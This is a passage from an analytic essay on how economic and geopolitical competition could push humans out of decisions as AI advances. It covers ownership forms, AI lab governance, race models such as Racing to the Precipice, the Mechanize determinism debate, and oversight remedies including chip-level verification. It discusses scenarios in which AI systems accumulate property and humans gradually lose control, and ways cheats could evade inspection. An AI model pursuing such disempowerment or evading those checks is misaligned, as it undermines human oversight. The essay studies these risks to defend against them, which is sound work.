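A socialist can accept everything Marx wrote about the individual capitalist and still reject the fifth premise, by arguing that firms compete for survival because they have separate private owners, and that a society could change this. An essay in Logic, a technology magazine, points out that peasants before capitalism could trade without depending on the market because they grew their own food. In a capitalist society, most people have to sell their labour and buy what they need. The compulsion to compete would then depend on how property is owned, and would not be permanent.

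A bank with a new owner would still have rivals. But if a single public body owned every bank, no branch would have to dismiss its loan officers to keep up with another. The socialist objection is therefore correct if ownership changes on a large enough scale.

The Soviet Union is the largest test. Its enterprises rarely faced bankruptcy or a domestic competitor, and they tended to employ more people than they needed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national computer network to help manage the planned economy. The leadership declined to fund the full project in 1970. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames this largely on ministries protecting their own power and budgets. Soviet ministries could refuse a useful technology without the risk of losing customers that a private company might face. The evidence is imperfect,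 because OGAS was extremely ambitious and might have failed even with full funding.

Public ownership had removed most competition between firms in the Soviet Union, but the state still had rivals abroad. In 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced economies and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. The government drove its enterprises hard because it feared other governments, and ordinary citizens had little say over the government or the enterprises.

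Investors can also weaken competition. Many large funds own shares in several competing companies, so the saver who owns part of the bank may also own part of its rival, and she gains nothing when one takes a borrower from the other. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Other economists have disputed the result. Even if it is right, a shareholder in both banks might want both to dismiss their loan officers to save money.

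### Whether people would keep the capital

Millidge argues that people could lose ownership of capital, even if they own all of it when advanced AI arrives. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, but within one or two centuries they had little influence, often without violence.

One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Aristocrats could have invested in these, but it's hard to invest in everything when much of the growth comes from new firms. Landlords also couldn't charge factory owners the full value of a site, because they didn't know how productive the factory would be. So some of the gains went to newcomers, who reinvested them. Millidge expects AI systems to accumulate property in the same way.

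He adds that even a small loss compounds. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy in every round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). They may still grow much richer. Millidge thinks most people could live better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

But the aristocrats lost ground to the people who owned the factories, not to the steam engines. The comparison is therefore better evidence that today's owners may lose their position than that AI systems will take it. AI systems could take it only if they held property or kept some of the income. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that acts independently of people. He thinks such AI is more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy driven by economic forces.

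Davidson gives three reasons to expect people to stay wealthier than AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earn more than their running costs, governments can tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

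A tax can stop the compounding loss that Millidge describes. Suppose that each year AI systems gain a fraction l of people's share of all capital, and a tax returns a fraction t of the AI systems' share. If people start the year with a share h, they end it with

h(1 − l) + t(1 − h)

Over time, people's share of all capital settles at t/(l + t). If AI systems earn 10 per cent on their capital and the government takes half of that in tax, t is 5 per cent. People then keep 83 per cent of capital if l is 1 per cent, and 33 per cent if l is 10 per cent. Without the tax, their share would fall to zero in both cases.

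The tax depends on a government that can collect it and wants to spend it on people. One of Davidson's respondents pointed out that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but if AI has made her labour worthless, a confiscated pension could leave her with nothing. Jan Kulveit added that taxes and property rights both depend on state enforcement. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state, and that many people will have capital of their own.

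Another difficulty is that many people lack access to the best investments. At the time of this exchange, in 2025, most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in the leading private AI developers. Davidson's side replied that such restrictions would also apply to AI systems, and would therefore favour the people who could invest over both AI and everyone else.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, with a similar conclusion. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return. Someone with $10 million will always have a thousand times as much as someone with $10,000, and neither can change this by working or starting a business. People who start with nothing will still have nothing unless someone gives them money.

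Davidson is more convincing about who will receive the income. He concludes that economic power will become concentrated among some people rather than lost by everyone. But Millidge's argument about managers and investors doesn't require AI to own anything. Both could be right if a small group of people kept nearly all the income but had little practical control over the companies that earned it.

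### What legal forms changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers chose unusual legal forms partly to keep investors from controlling them. One of them, OpenAI, began as a non-profit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board kept control of the company.

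OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but lacked practical control of the company, partly because a competitor was ready to hire all its staff. The episode is only a partial test of whether a non-profit board could slow a company down, because the directors explained their decision badly and didn't say it was about safety.

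Competition for capital then changed OpenAI's legal form. The company needed vast sums for computing, and SoftBank, an investor, could cut its funding if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the new company and kept the right to appoint its directors.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded in 2021, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained the right to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust was in place when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees made the new policy more cautious than it would otherwise have been.

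A rough comparison of AI companies' policies on military work suggests that their differences don't follow legal form very closely. OpenAI, under its non-profit board, removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024. Google, owned by an ordinary listed company, dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, while its executives wrote of a global competition for AI leadership. Anthropic kept two limits and lost its Pentagon contract over them.

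On the other hand, the companies that announced pauses in training in 2026 were the two with unusual legal forms. Those forms may have made pausing easier, since directors of a company with a public purpose can better defend a decision that costs money. But both companies had recently disclosed incidents with their own AI, and people who care about safety probably chose the legal forms. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of the legal form from the effect of the people who chose it.

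### Workers and governments as owners

Worker cooperatives are a better test, because there are many more of them and their owners have a strong reason to protect human jobs. John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared Italian cooperatives with conventional firms from 1982 to 1994 in a peer-reviewed 2006 paper, *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*. Wages in the cooperatives were about 14 per cent lower and varied more, while employment was steadier. Members evidently responded to bad years more by cutting their pay than by cutting jobs.

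Gabriel Burdín found in 2014 that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were roughly 30 per cent less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional firms. Different owners can apparently respond to the same market differently and survive, which counts against a strict version of the fifth premise. But founders may set up worker-managed firms only in businesses that suit that form of ownership, so the result doesn't show that any bank could become one and do equally well.

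Lower pay would not protect the loan officers' jobs for long if AI kept improving. In the earlier example, a review costs $20, and with the better system it is worth doing only if an error costs more than $40,000. If the officers owned the bank and took a 14 per cent pay cut, a review would cost $17.20 and the threshold would fall to $34,400. For loans where an error costs $10,000, a review saves only $5. The officers could still vote to keep their jobs reviewing those loans, but they would have to give up three quarters of their pay for the reviews to break even.

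Workers may not object to automation. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdín and Fabio Landini analysed a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with formal employee representation were more likely to use robots and similar technology. Representation is weaker than ownership, and the survey shows only a correlation. But members of a cooperative might well welcome AI that took over dull work, and later find that they had also given up decisions they cared about.

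State-owned firms can resist market pressure for longer if the government covers their losses, which the economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint". This slack lasts as long as the government is willing to pay. In the 1990s China exposed its state enterprises to more competition and made it harder for them to borrow. The enterprises laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, by the government's count. Many of them were badly run, so competition was not the only cause, but public ownership did not prevent the layoffs.

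Germany's municipal savings banks fall between these cases. They have a public duty to serve their region and don't have to maximize profit, but they have closed thousands of branches as customers moved to online banking. They hardly compete with one another, because they coordinate through a rule that generally keeps each bank to its own district. But the rule doesn't protect them from competitors that reach customers through an app.

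### One public project

A government could go further and merge its country's leading AI developers into one public project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A merger would end the race between American companies, so the project could require human approval for every important step in AI research without falling behind a domestic competitor that skipped it.

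If the US government owned every AI developer in the country, it could still worry about China. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear weapons under state control and had no domestic rival, but the American stockpile still grew to more than 30,000 warheads and the Soviet one to about 40,000. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the most dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere, which would have removed the foreign rival too. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

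The Manhattan Project also suggests that a public project can outlast the rivalry that started it. The Americans began because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Still, a government that had merged its AI developers to beat China might not slow down if China did.

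| Change of ownership | Competitors that remain | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Savers, workers or a city buy one firm | All of them | The new owners, within what the market allows |
| The same investors hold shares in every firm | All of them, perhaps competing less | Fund managers |
| One public project per country | Foreign governments | Whoever controls the government |
| One international project | None, if every country with the means takes part | Whoever controls the project |

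The fifth premise holds for the first change in the table and mostly for the second. It fails for the others to the extent that they remove rivals. But a public project that removes rivals also removes some of the protections they provide. Today, a researcher who objects to what her employer is doing can work for another, and a company can refuse a government contract, as Anthropic did. If the government ran the only employer, the researcher could only resign, and there would be no independent company to refuse a contract.

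Rose Hadshar and Davidson weighed these trade-offs in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They were unsure whether it would calm the race with China or intensify it. Cordelli has a related doubt about a state like contemporary China. She thinks it could plan investment better than markets do but might leave the decisions to technocrats. A democratic government could set up a single project with good intentions and firm rules, then lose an election to people who didn't share those intentions or want those rules. Aligned AI would then carry out the new government's orders as faithfully as it had the old one's.

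## How strong the pressure is and whether rivals can agree to resist it

Merging all rivals into one project would end the competition between them, but it would concentrate power. If the rivals stay separate, whether human oversight survives depends on how far each can fall behind and still compete, and on whether they can agree to hold back together.

### What gives a firm or state slack

In the earlier lending example, a $20 review saved only $5 for a bank that used the better AI system and bore a tenth of the losses, so each review cost the bank a net $15. A bank with enough slack, such as one that clears $100 on every loan after its other expenses, can pay that indefinitely, but one that clears only $10 loses $5 on every loan it reviews.

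Monopoly profit is one source of such a margin. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, and its profits paid for Bell Labs, where researchers could spend years on work with no immediate use. A protected market is another source. American shipyards charge several times as much as Asian yards for a merchant ship, and they survive largely because a 1920 law reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels. For states, secure borders matter most. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers, which would have been reckless for a country bordering Germany.

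A lead over competitors also gives a company slack, but pausing uses it up. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still finish first, but its lead shrinks to three months. A monopolist, by contrast, earns its margin again every year. Secure borders can last for centuries and then fail suddenly when technology changes. Japan's rulers shut out most foreigners in the 1630s, and the country's firearms changed little for two hundred years, until American steamships with modern guns arrived in 1853.

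A firm under little competitive pressure can keep people in its decisions, but the lack of pressure doesn't give it a reason to. A monopoly bank could still replace its loan officers with AI and pay the savings to its shareholders. The selection explanation can therefore be tested by comparing banks with wide and thin profit margins. If both remove people from lending equally fast, the main cause is probably the wish to cut costs, which even a bank without rivals would have.

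### A few dozen leaders

Even rivals with little room to fall behind could keep people in charge if all of them did. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this should be feasible because few states and companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would have to agree. They deal with one another repeatedly, and none of them wants to lose control. Governments can regulate the companies, and trustworthy AI could help everyone negotiate.

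Kulveit denies that a few dozen people control these institutions, for the reasons he gave about kings and tax offices. Davidson raises other objections himself. The relevant group might include hundreds of senior employees, officials and company owners, and democratic checks and balances would make it harder for them to act together. They might refuse a deal that benefits both sides because they think the other side is wicked, as people do in long wars. If they expected to stay alive and comfortable, they might not care enough about what happens after that.

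Another participant in the discussion pointed out that rivals who want to cooperate still have to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. For example, an agreement to freeze AI development today favours whoever is ahead. The company in second place would rather freeze in six months, when it hopes to have caught up.

That participant also doubted that leaders would care enough about losing control. A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power followed by the loss of control to AI. If enough people accepted such deals, the others would have to compete with them in the meantime. Davidson thought that a leader with aligned AI could do better by handing control to a system that kept representing the leader's interests.

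### When a promise holds

Davidson calls the situation an iterated prisoner's dilemma, meaning one that the same players face repeatedly. For example, two AI developers might decide every quarter whether people must approve the important steps in their research.

| | The other keeps the rule | The other drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from keeping it** | 3 | 0 |
| **Payoff from dropping it** | 5 | 1 |

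In a single quarter, dropping the rule always pays more. But if the developers expect to meet again, each can promise to keep the rule as long as the other does, and threaten to drop it for good if the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next quarter compared with this one. Keeping the rule forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later quarter, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good if

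δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the other developer takes two quarters to detect the cheating, the cheater gets 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5. If the payoff from cheating is 20 because the winner takes most of the market, the fraction becomes (20 − 3)/(20 − 1).

| Payoff from cheating | Quarters before the other responds | Lowest weight on the future that sustains the promise |
|---|---|---|
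| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 |

An ordinary company can meet all of these conditions. If it values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, its δ is about 0.97 per quarter. With a payoff of 5, it would keep its promise even if it could cheat for six and a half years before its rival responded. With a payoff of 20, it would cheat if it expected its rival to take more than about a year to respond.

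How much the future matters to each developer also depends on how likely the contest is to continue. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that it ends, for example because a third company wins. The promise then survives only if the other side responds to cheating within 18 months when cheating yields 5, or within about three months when it yields 20. If a cheat could gain a lead so large that the other developer could never respond, the threat of a response would be empty, however patient the developers were.

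An unequal deal is also harder to sustain. If the agreement gives one developer a payoff of 4 and the other 2, the first keeps to the deal if its weight on future payoffs is above 0.25, but the second does so only above 0.75.

Davidson is therefore right that repeated dealings make cooperation possible. They don't guarantee it, because if two developers each expect the other to drop the rule every quarter, each does best by dropping it too. An agreement can also end by mistake, if one developer wrongly concludes that the other has cheated and carries out the threat that was meant to deter cheating.

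Rivals find it hardest to agree when the winner would gain a decisive advantage and cheating is hard to detect, as it is with an agreement to keep human oversight. Inspectors may be able to tell whether a company is running a very large data centre, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer who approved a thousand experiments thought about any of them. A developer could officially require human approval while its engineers approved everything without review, much as the bank's loan officers signed whatever appeared on the screen.

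AI might help with checking, but Davidson argues that this is difficult too. One country's AI could verify that another's will honour a commitment only by inspecting its code and training data. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass its secrets to the first. It could trust that AI only after verifying it, which would require access to the first country's code and training data.

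### A race that happens once

In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete only once to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

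A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and there are n teams, they all choose

s = µ/(e × n)

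or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety. A high µ makes the race safer, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill matters much more than risk-taking.

The results change if teams know more. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

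| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. More information about capabilities also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, while one that knows every team's capability takes risks if a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable.

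Adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, rather than increase it, if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With more teams, a weak and therefore reckless one is less likely to win. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

The column where everyone knows everything also shows exactly how much safety a lead allows. Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. By staying behind, it gets s × (1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of a quarter of a point and an enmity of 1, the leader can set safety as high as 25 per cent without being overtaken. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises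 that limit to 50 per cent.

If human approval slows research, teams in this model would cut it along with other precautions. But the teams choose only once, and they cannot talk to one another, watch their rivals or punish them later. Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the model's percentages show only the direction of each effect.

### Rivals who can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

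In the model, a pattern of behaviour is stable if neither firm would want to abandon it. If the risk is low and the firms start level, racing is the only stable pattern. If the risk is moderate, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without a treaty or a regulator. Each does so out of self-interest, partly because it expects its rival to start racing again if it cheats.

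Profit-seeking firms may prefer to hold back only when the risk of disaster is large. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. In the constant-risk version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back together is then worth more to the firms only if racing carries at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Holding back would be better for society at a much lower risk, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

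Faster safety research and greater patience also favour restraint, but even with very fast safety research, racing remains stable at some levels of risk. The result depends on a disaster that ruins both firms, and the gradual loss of human control may not be such a disaster. A bank that has removed people from lending may be more profitable than ever, and if its owners never experience the loss of control as a disaster, fear of disaster won't make them hold back.

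Information about rivals makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Both results can be true because the models differ in how many decisions each firm makes. A team that decides only once is tempted to abandon restraint when it knows a rival is close behind, while a firm that decides repeatedly can respond to what it sees its rival do. AI companies repeatedly decide how fast to go, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits most of the race better. *Racing to the Precipice* would fit the end of the race better if one last step decided everything.

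Both models combine competition with other reasons for haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future profits, the risk that each firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. A firm without rivals would still be impatient and still endanger the public. An agreement between firms could remove the pressure of the contest but would not change their impatience.

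A model with only two players may make agreement look easier than it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models the race with two players, though it acknowledges that smaller states and private companies may be competing too. With ten rivals, any one of them can break the agreement, and the others may not know whom to punish.

### People playing the race

Models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race game. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had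 a one in five chance of ending after each round.

The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs. Before collecting the data, they predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely in general. The results supported neither prediction, and many people chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

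A player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe as if the opponent had also played safe. When both had just played safe, each step the player was ahead cut those odds by about a quarter, which fits the idea that a lead gives a player more room to play safe.

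Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The effect of a lead was also statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Winners had played unsafely more often than losers on average, presumably because unsafe play was faster. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people act when a disaster would hurt both players.

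Still, the result suggests that increasing the risk reckless developers themselves face may change behavior less than reducing rivals' fear of falling behind. It also suggests that one company's caution can encourage caution in another, because players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may have encouraged some caution at other companies, even though neither company could slow the whole industry alone.

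Whether AI would help rivals coordinate, as Davidson hopes, may depend on the strategies it chooses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests leading language models on the same game and extends it to more than two companies. According to its full title, the models followed extreme policies, while people's behaviour was more varied. A board that asked such a model for advice on racing might get a more one-sided answer than its own members would give.

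### Whether the path is already fixed

Some people think this analysis of agreements is irrelevant because nobody can change where technology is going. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue this in *The future of AI is already written*, on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way.

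Their first argument is that inventions appear when the conditions are right, whoever is working on them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilizations that had never met, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, each developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy.

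They then argue that societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. They don't count human cloning as an exception, because it would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. AI that replaces workers would give an advantage quickly, and a country that refused it would fall far behind.

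Drago answered later the same month in *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He argues that useful technologies don't always appear or spread when the ingredients are there. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. A defender of Mechanize could reply that wheels and concrete did spread eventually. Drago says this reply makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any missing technology will arrive later.

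That criticism is fair as long as an advantage counts as "decisive" only because countries ended up adopting the technology. The theory would become testable if somebody measured the advantage first and then predicted which countries would adopt the technology, and by when.

Renewable energy is Drago's best example. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidized it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar now competes on price. He wants the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and he thinks it should happen now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it.

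The example shows that governments can change which technology wins a competition. In this case they made the alternative cheaper, but the cost of human review probably can't fall in the same way. Solar panels get cheaper when factories produce millions of them, while each loan review takes up an officer's time no matter how many are done. AI that helps the officer read faster would narrow the cost gap, but probably not close it.

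Drago also notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and says that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This is a weaker point, since the company's founders claim they can make the outcome happen sooner, which is a good reason to hire engineers. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate, as Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that serves individual users.

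A person can also believe that technology is hard to stop and still dread the result. In *Water Above the Ocean*, another technological determinist says this belief is why he worries about governments that no longer need their citizens' work.

In his reply to Mechanize, Kulveit grants that humanity does not yet act as one well-coordinated agent, but argues that its ability to act together can grow, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. He doesn't show that coordination will improve in time, and more than a decade of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons has produced no treaty, which gives some reason to doubt that it will. But showing that coordination could improve in time would be enough to refute the claim that the outcome is certain.

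### One rival alone and all of them together

Mechanize's argument conflates the claim that no single company or country can stop the automation of human decisions with the claim that all of them together cannot. The first can be true even if the second is false. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is the only one to keep its rule gets 0 and changes nothing, but if both developers keep it, each gets 3 instead of the 1 they get when both break it.

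The historical examples in the Mechanize essay mostly support the first claim. Britain alone banned the export of its industrial machinery, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but not every country did, and the software spread over the internet. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, but they did not rule all of Europe, and Protestantism kept growing. Countries around the world held back from cloning, and it is the only technology on the list that has not spread. Mechanize may be right that the rewards of cloning were too distant to tempt anyone, so it doesn't prove that countries would hold back from AI, but none of these cases shows that they would fail if they tried together.

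Barnett and colleagues also concede that even if people can't give up a transformative technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". A rule that people must approve certain decisions would be regulation of this kind. So even if their argument about invention succeeds, it leaves open whether armies and banks have to use AI without human oversight. Their argument against keeping that oversight is the usual competitive one, that companies which fully automate will beat those that don't, and a rule for all companies would answer it.

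An agreement among the leading developers can give them room to slow down even if many competitors don't join. Suppose that three developers are within three months of one another and everyone else is at least nine months behind. One of the three can pause alone for up to three months before a competitor overtakes it. If all three pause together, they have nine months before the best outsider catches up.

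An agreement also needs parties who prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, as both players do in a prisoner's dilemma. Mechanize's founders would not, since they think the benefits of full automation, such as medical cures, far outweigh its harms. A company run by people who agree with them would have no reason to accept restraint, even if its rivals could prove they were keeping their promises. Only a government could make such a company hold back.

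The leaders' interests may also differ from everybody else's. Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could wait in a bunker during a ferocious competition and later take control of the resources their AI systems have won. An agreement among a few dozen leaders could therefore preserve their own power while most people still lose theirs. The heads of the largest banks, for example, might agree to keep for themselves the power to overrule their lending systems, but still lay off every loan officer.

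## What follows for technical and political remedies

If rivalry pushes people out of decisions, a remedy has to work among rivals, some of whom may refuse it. One test of any proposal is therefore whether it still works if one rival refuses. Suppose 19 of a country's 20 lenders adopt a measure that keeps their loan officers at work. If borrowers then move to the twentieth lender, the measure probably won't last.

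### One refusal

| Remedy | What it changes | If one rival declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | How an AI system behaves | The others still have safer systems, but the rival may be faster |
| Cheaper, AI-assisted review | The cost of human oversight | The others lose less ground, and none once review pays for itself |
| Liability | Who bears the loss from an error | The rival pays for its own errors, if a court can reach it and it has the money |
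| Mandatory human oversight | What every firm in a country must do | The rival breaks the law at home, but may operate legally abroad |
| Audits | What outsiders know about a firm | Outsiders learn that it refused, and may not care |
| Verification technology | Whether rivals can detect cheating | The others at least know that they can't trust it |
| Treaty | What every member state must do | The treaty can survive if the rival is far behind, but not if it leads |

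Alignment training protects a bank from the losses that a faulty lending system would cause, but it doesn't slow down a faster rival.

Liability does more to counter the pressure from a rival. In the earlier example, a $20 review prevents $50 of damage on average, but a bank that bears a tenth of the damage saves only $5. If the law made the bank bear 40 per cent, the review would save it $20 and the bank would break even. A slower bank also loses $10 of business per application, which raises the break-even share to 60 per cent. A rule that made every lender take a day would remove that loss and bring the share back to 40 per cent. Software that made each review a quarter cheaper would then lower it to 30 per cent.

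A bank that dismisses its officers under such a law pays for its own mistakes, so the other 19 banks have less reason to do the same. The law fails if the bank goes bankrupt before it pays, or if borrowers can't prove what went wrong. From 9 December 2026, new European rules on product liability cover software, including AI, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A shopkeeper can't claim under these rules if her business fails because a system wrongly refused her a loan.

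Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and spending some of the money on keeping people at work in important sectors. A subsidy of $15 per review would cover the gap between the $20 cost and the $5 saving, so a bank would gain nothing by turning it down. However, a bank could also collect the subsidy for files its officers signed without reading.

Mandatory oversight has the same weakness. A bank that makes 200,000 loans a year and saves $15 on each by faking the review would save $3 million a year. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the more firms will try to get around them. They also expect the rules to be much less effective if only some countries adopt them, because the richest economies might then be those whose people have the least influence. They conclude that limits on AI's influence will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though these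 may allow time to find something better.

### Technical work that changes the contest

By technical work on AI safety, most people mean alignment training, which changes how a system behaves. Other technical work leaves the system as it is and changes how much restraint costs, or whether rivals can see that restraint. For example, the software that helped people check court filings in over 25 per cent less time didn't make any AI system more obedient, but similar software could affect whether a bank keeps its loan officers.

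Some research serves both technical and political remedies. If engineers could reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, the developer could correct the model, and a rival could check the developer's promises about it. Treating the two kinds of remedy as separate hides how much a treaty may depend on this research.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether anyone is breaking an agreement's rules on training large models.

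1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training that produced the model.
3. Inspectors pick some chips, read the fingerprints and rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether they match.
4. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a forbidden training run uses 1 per cent of a country's chips and inspectors check 500 at random, the chance that they miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. This holds only if the country has declared all its chips and nobody has tampered with the fingerprints.

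*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) responds to those difficulties by describing six largely independent layers of checking, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against experts trying to defeat it.

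These methods can show what a computer did, but not how carefully a person reviewed it. An agreement could instead cover something easier to observe, such as when a model is first used. If developers had to wait 60 days after training a new model before using it for research, as Amodei proposes, inspectors could compare the models running on a company's chips with the dates on which it finished training them. A company could still skip studying the model, but it would no longer save time by doing so.

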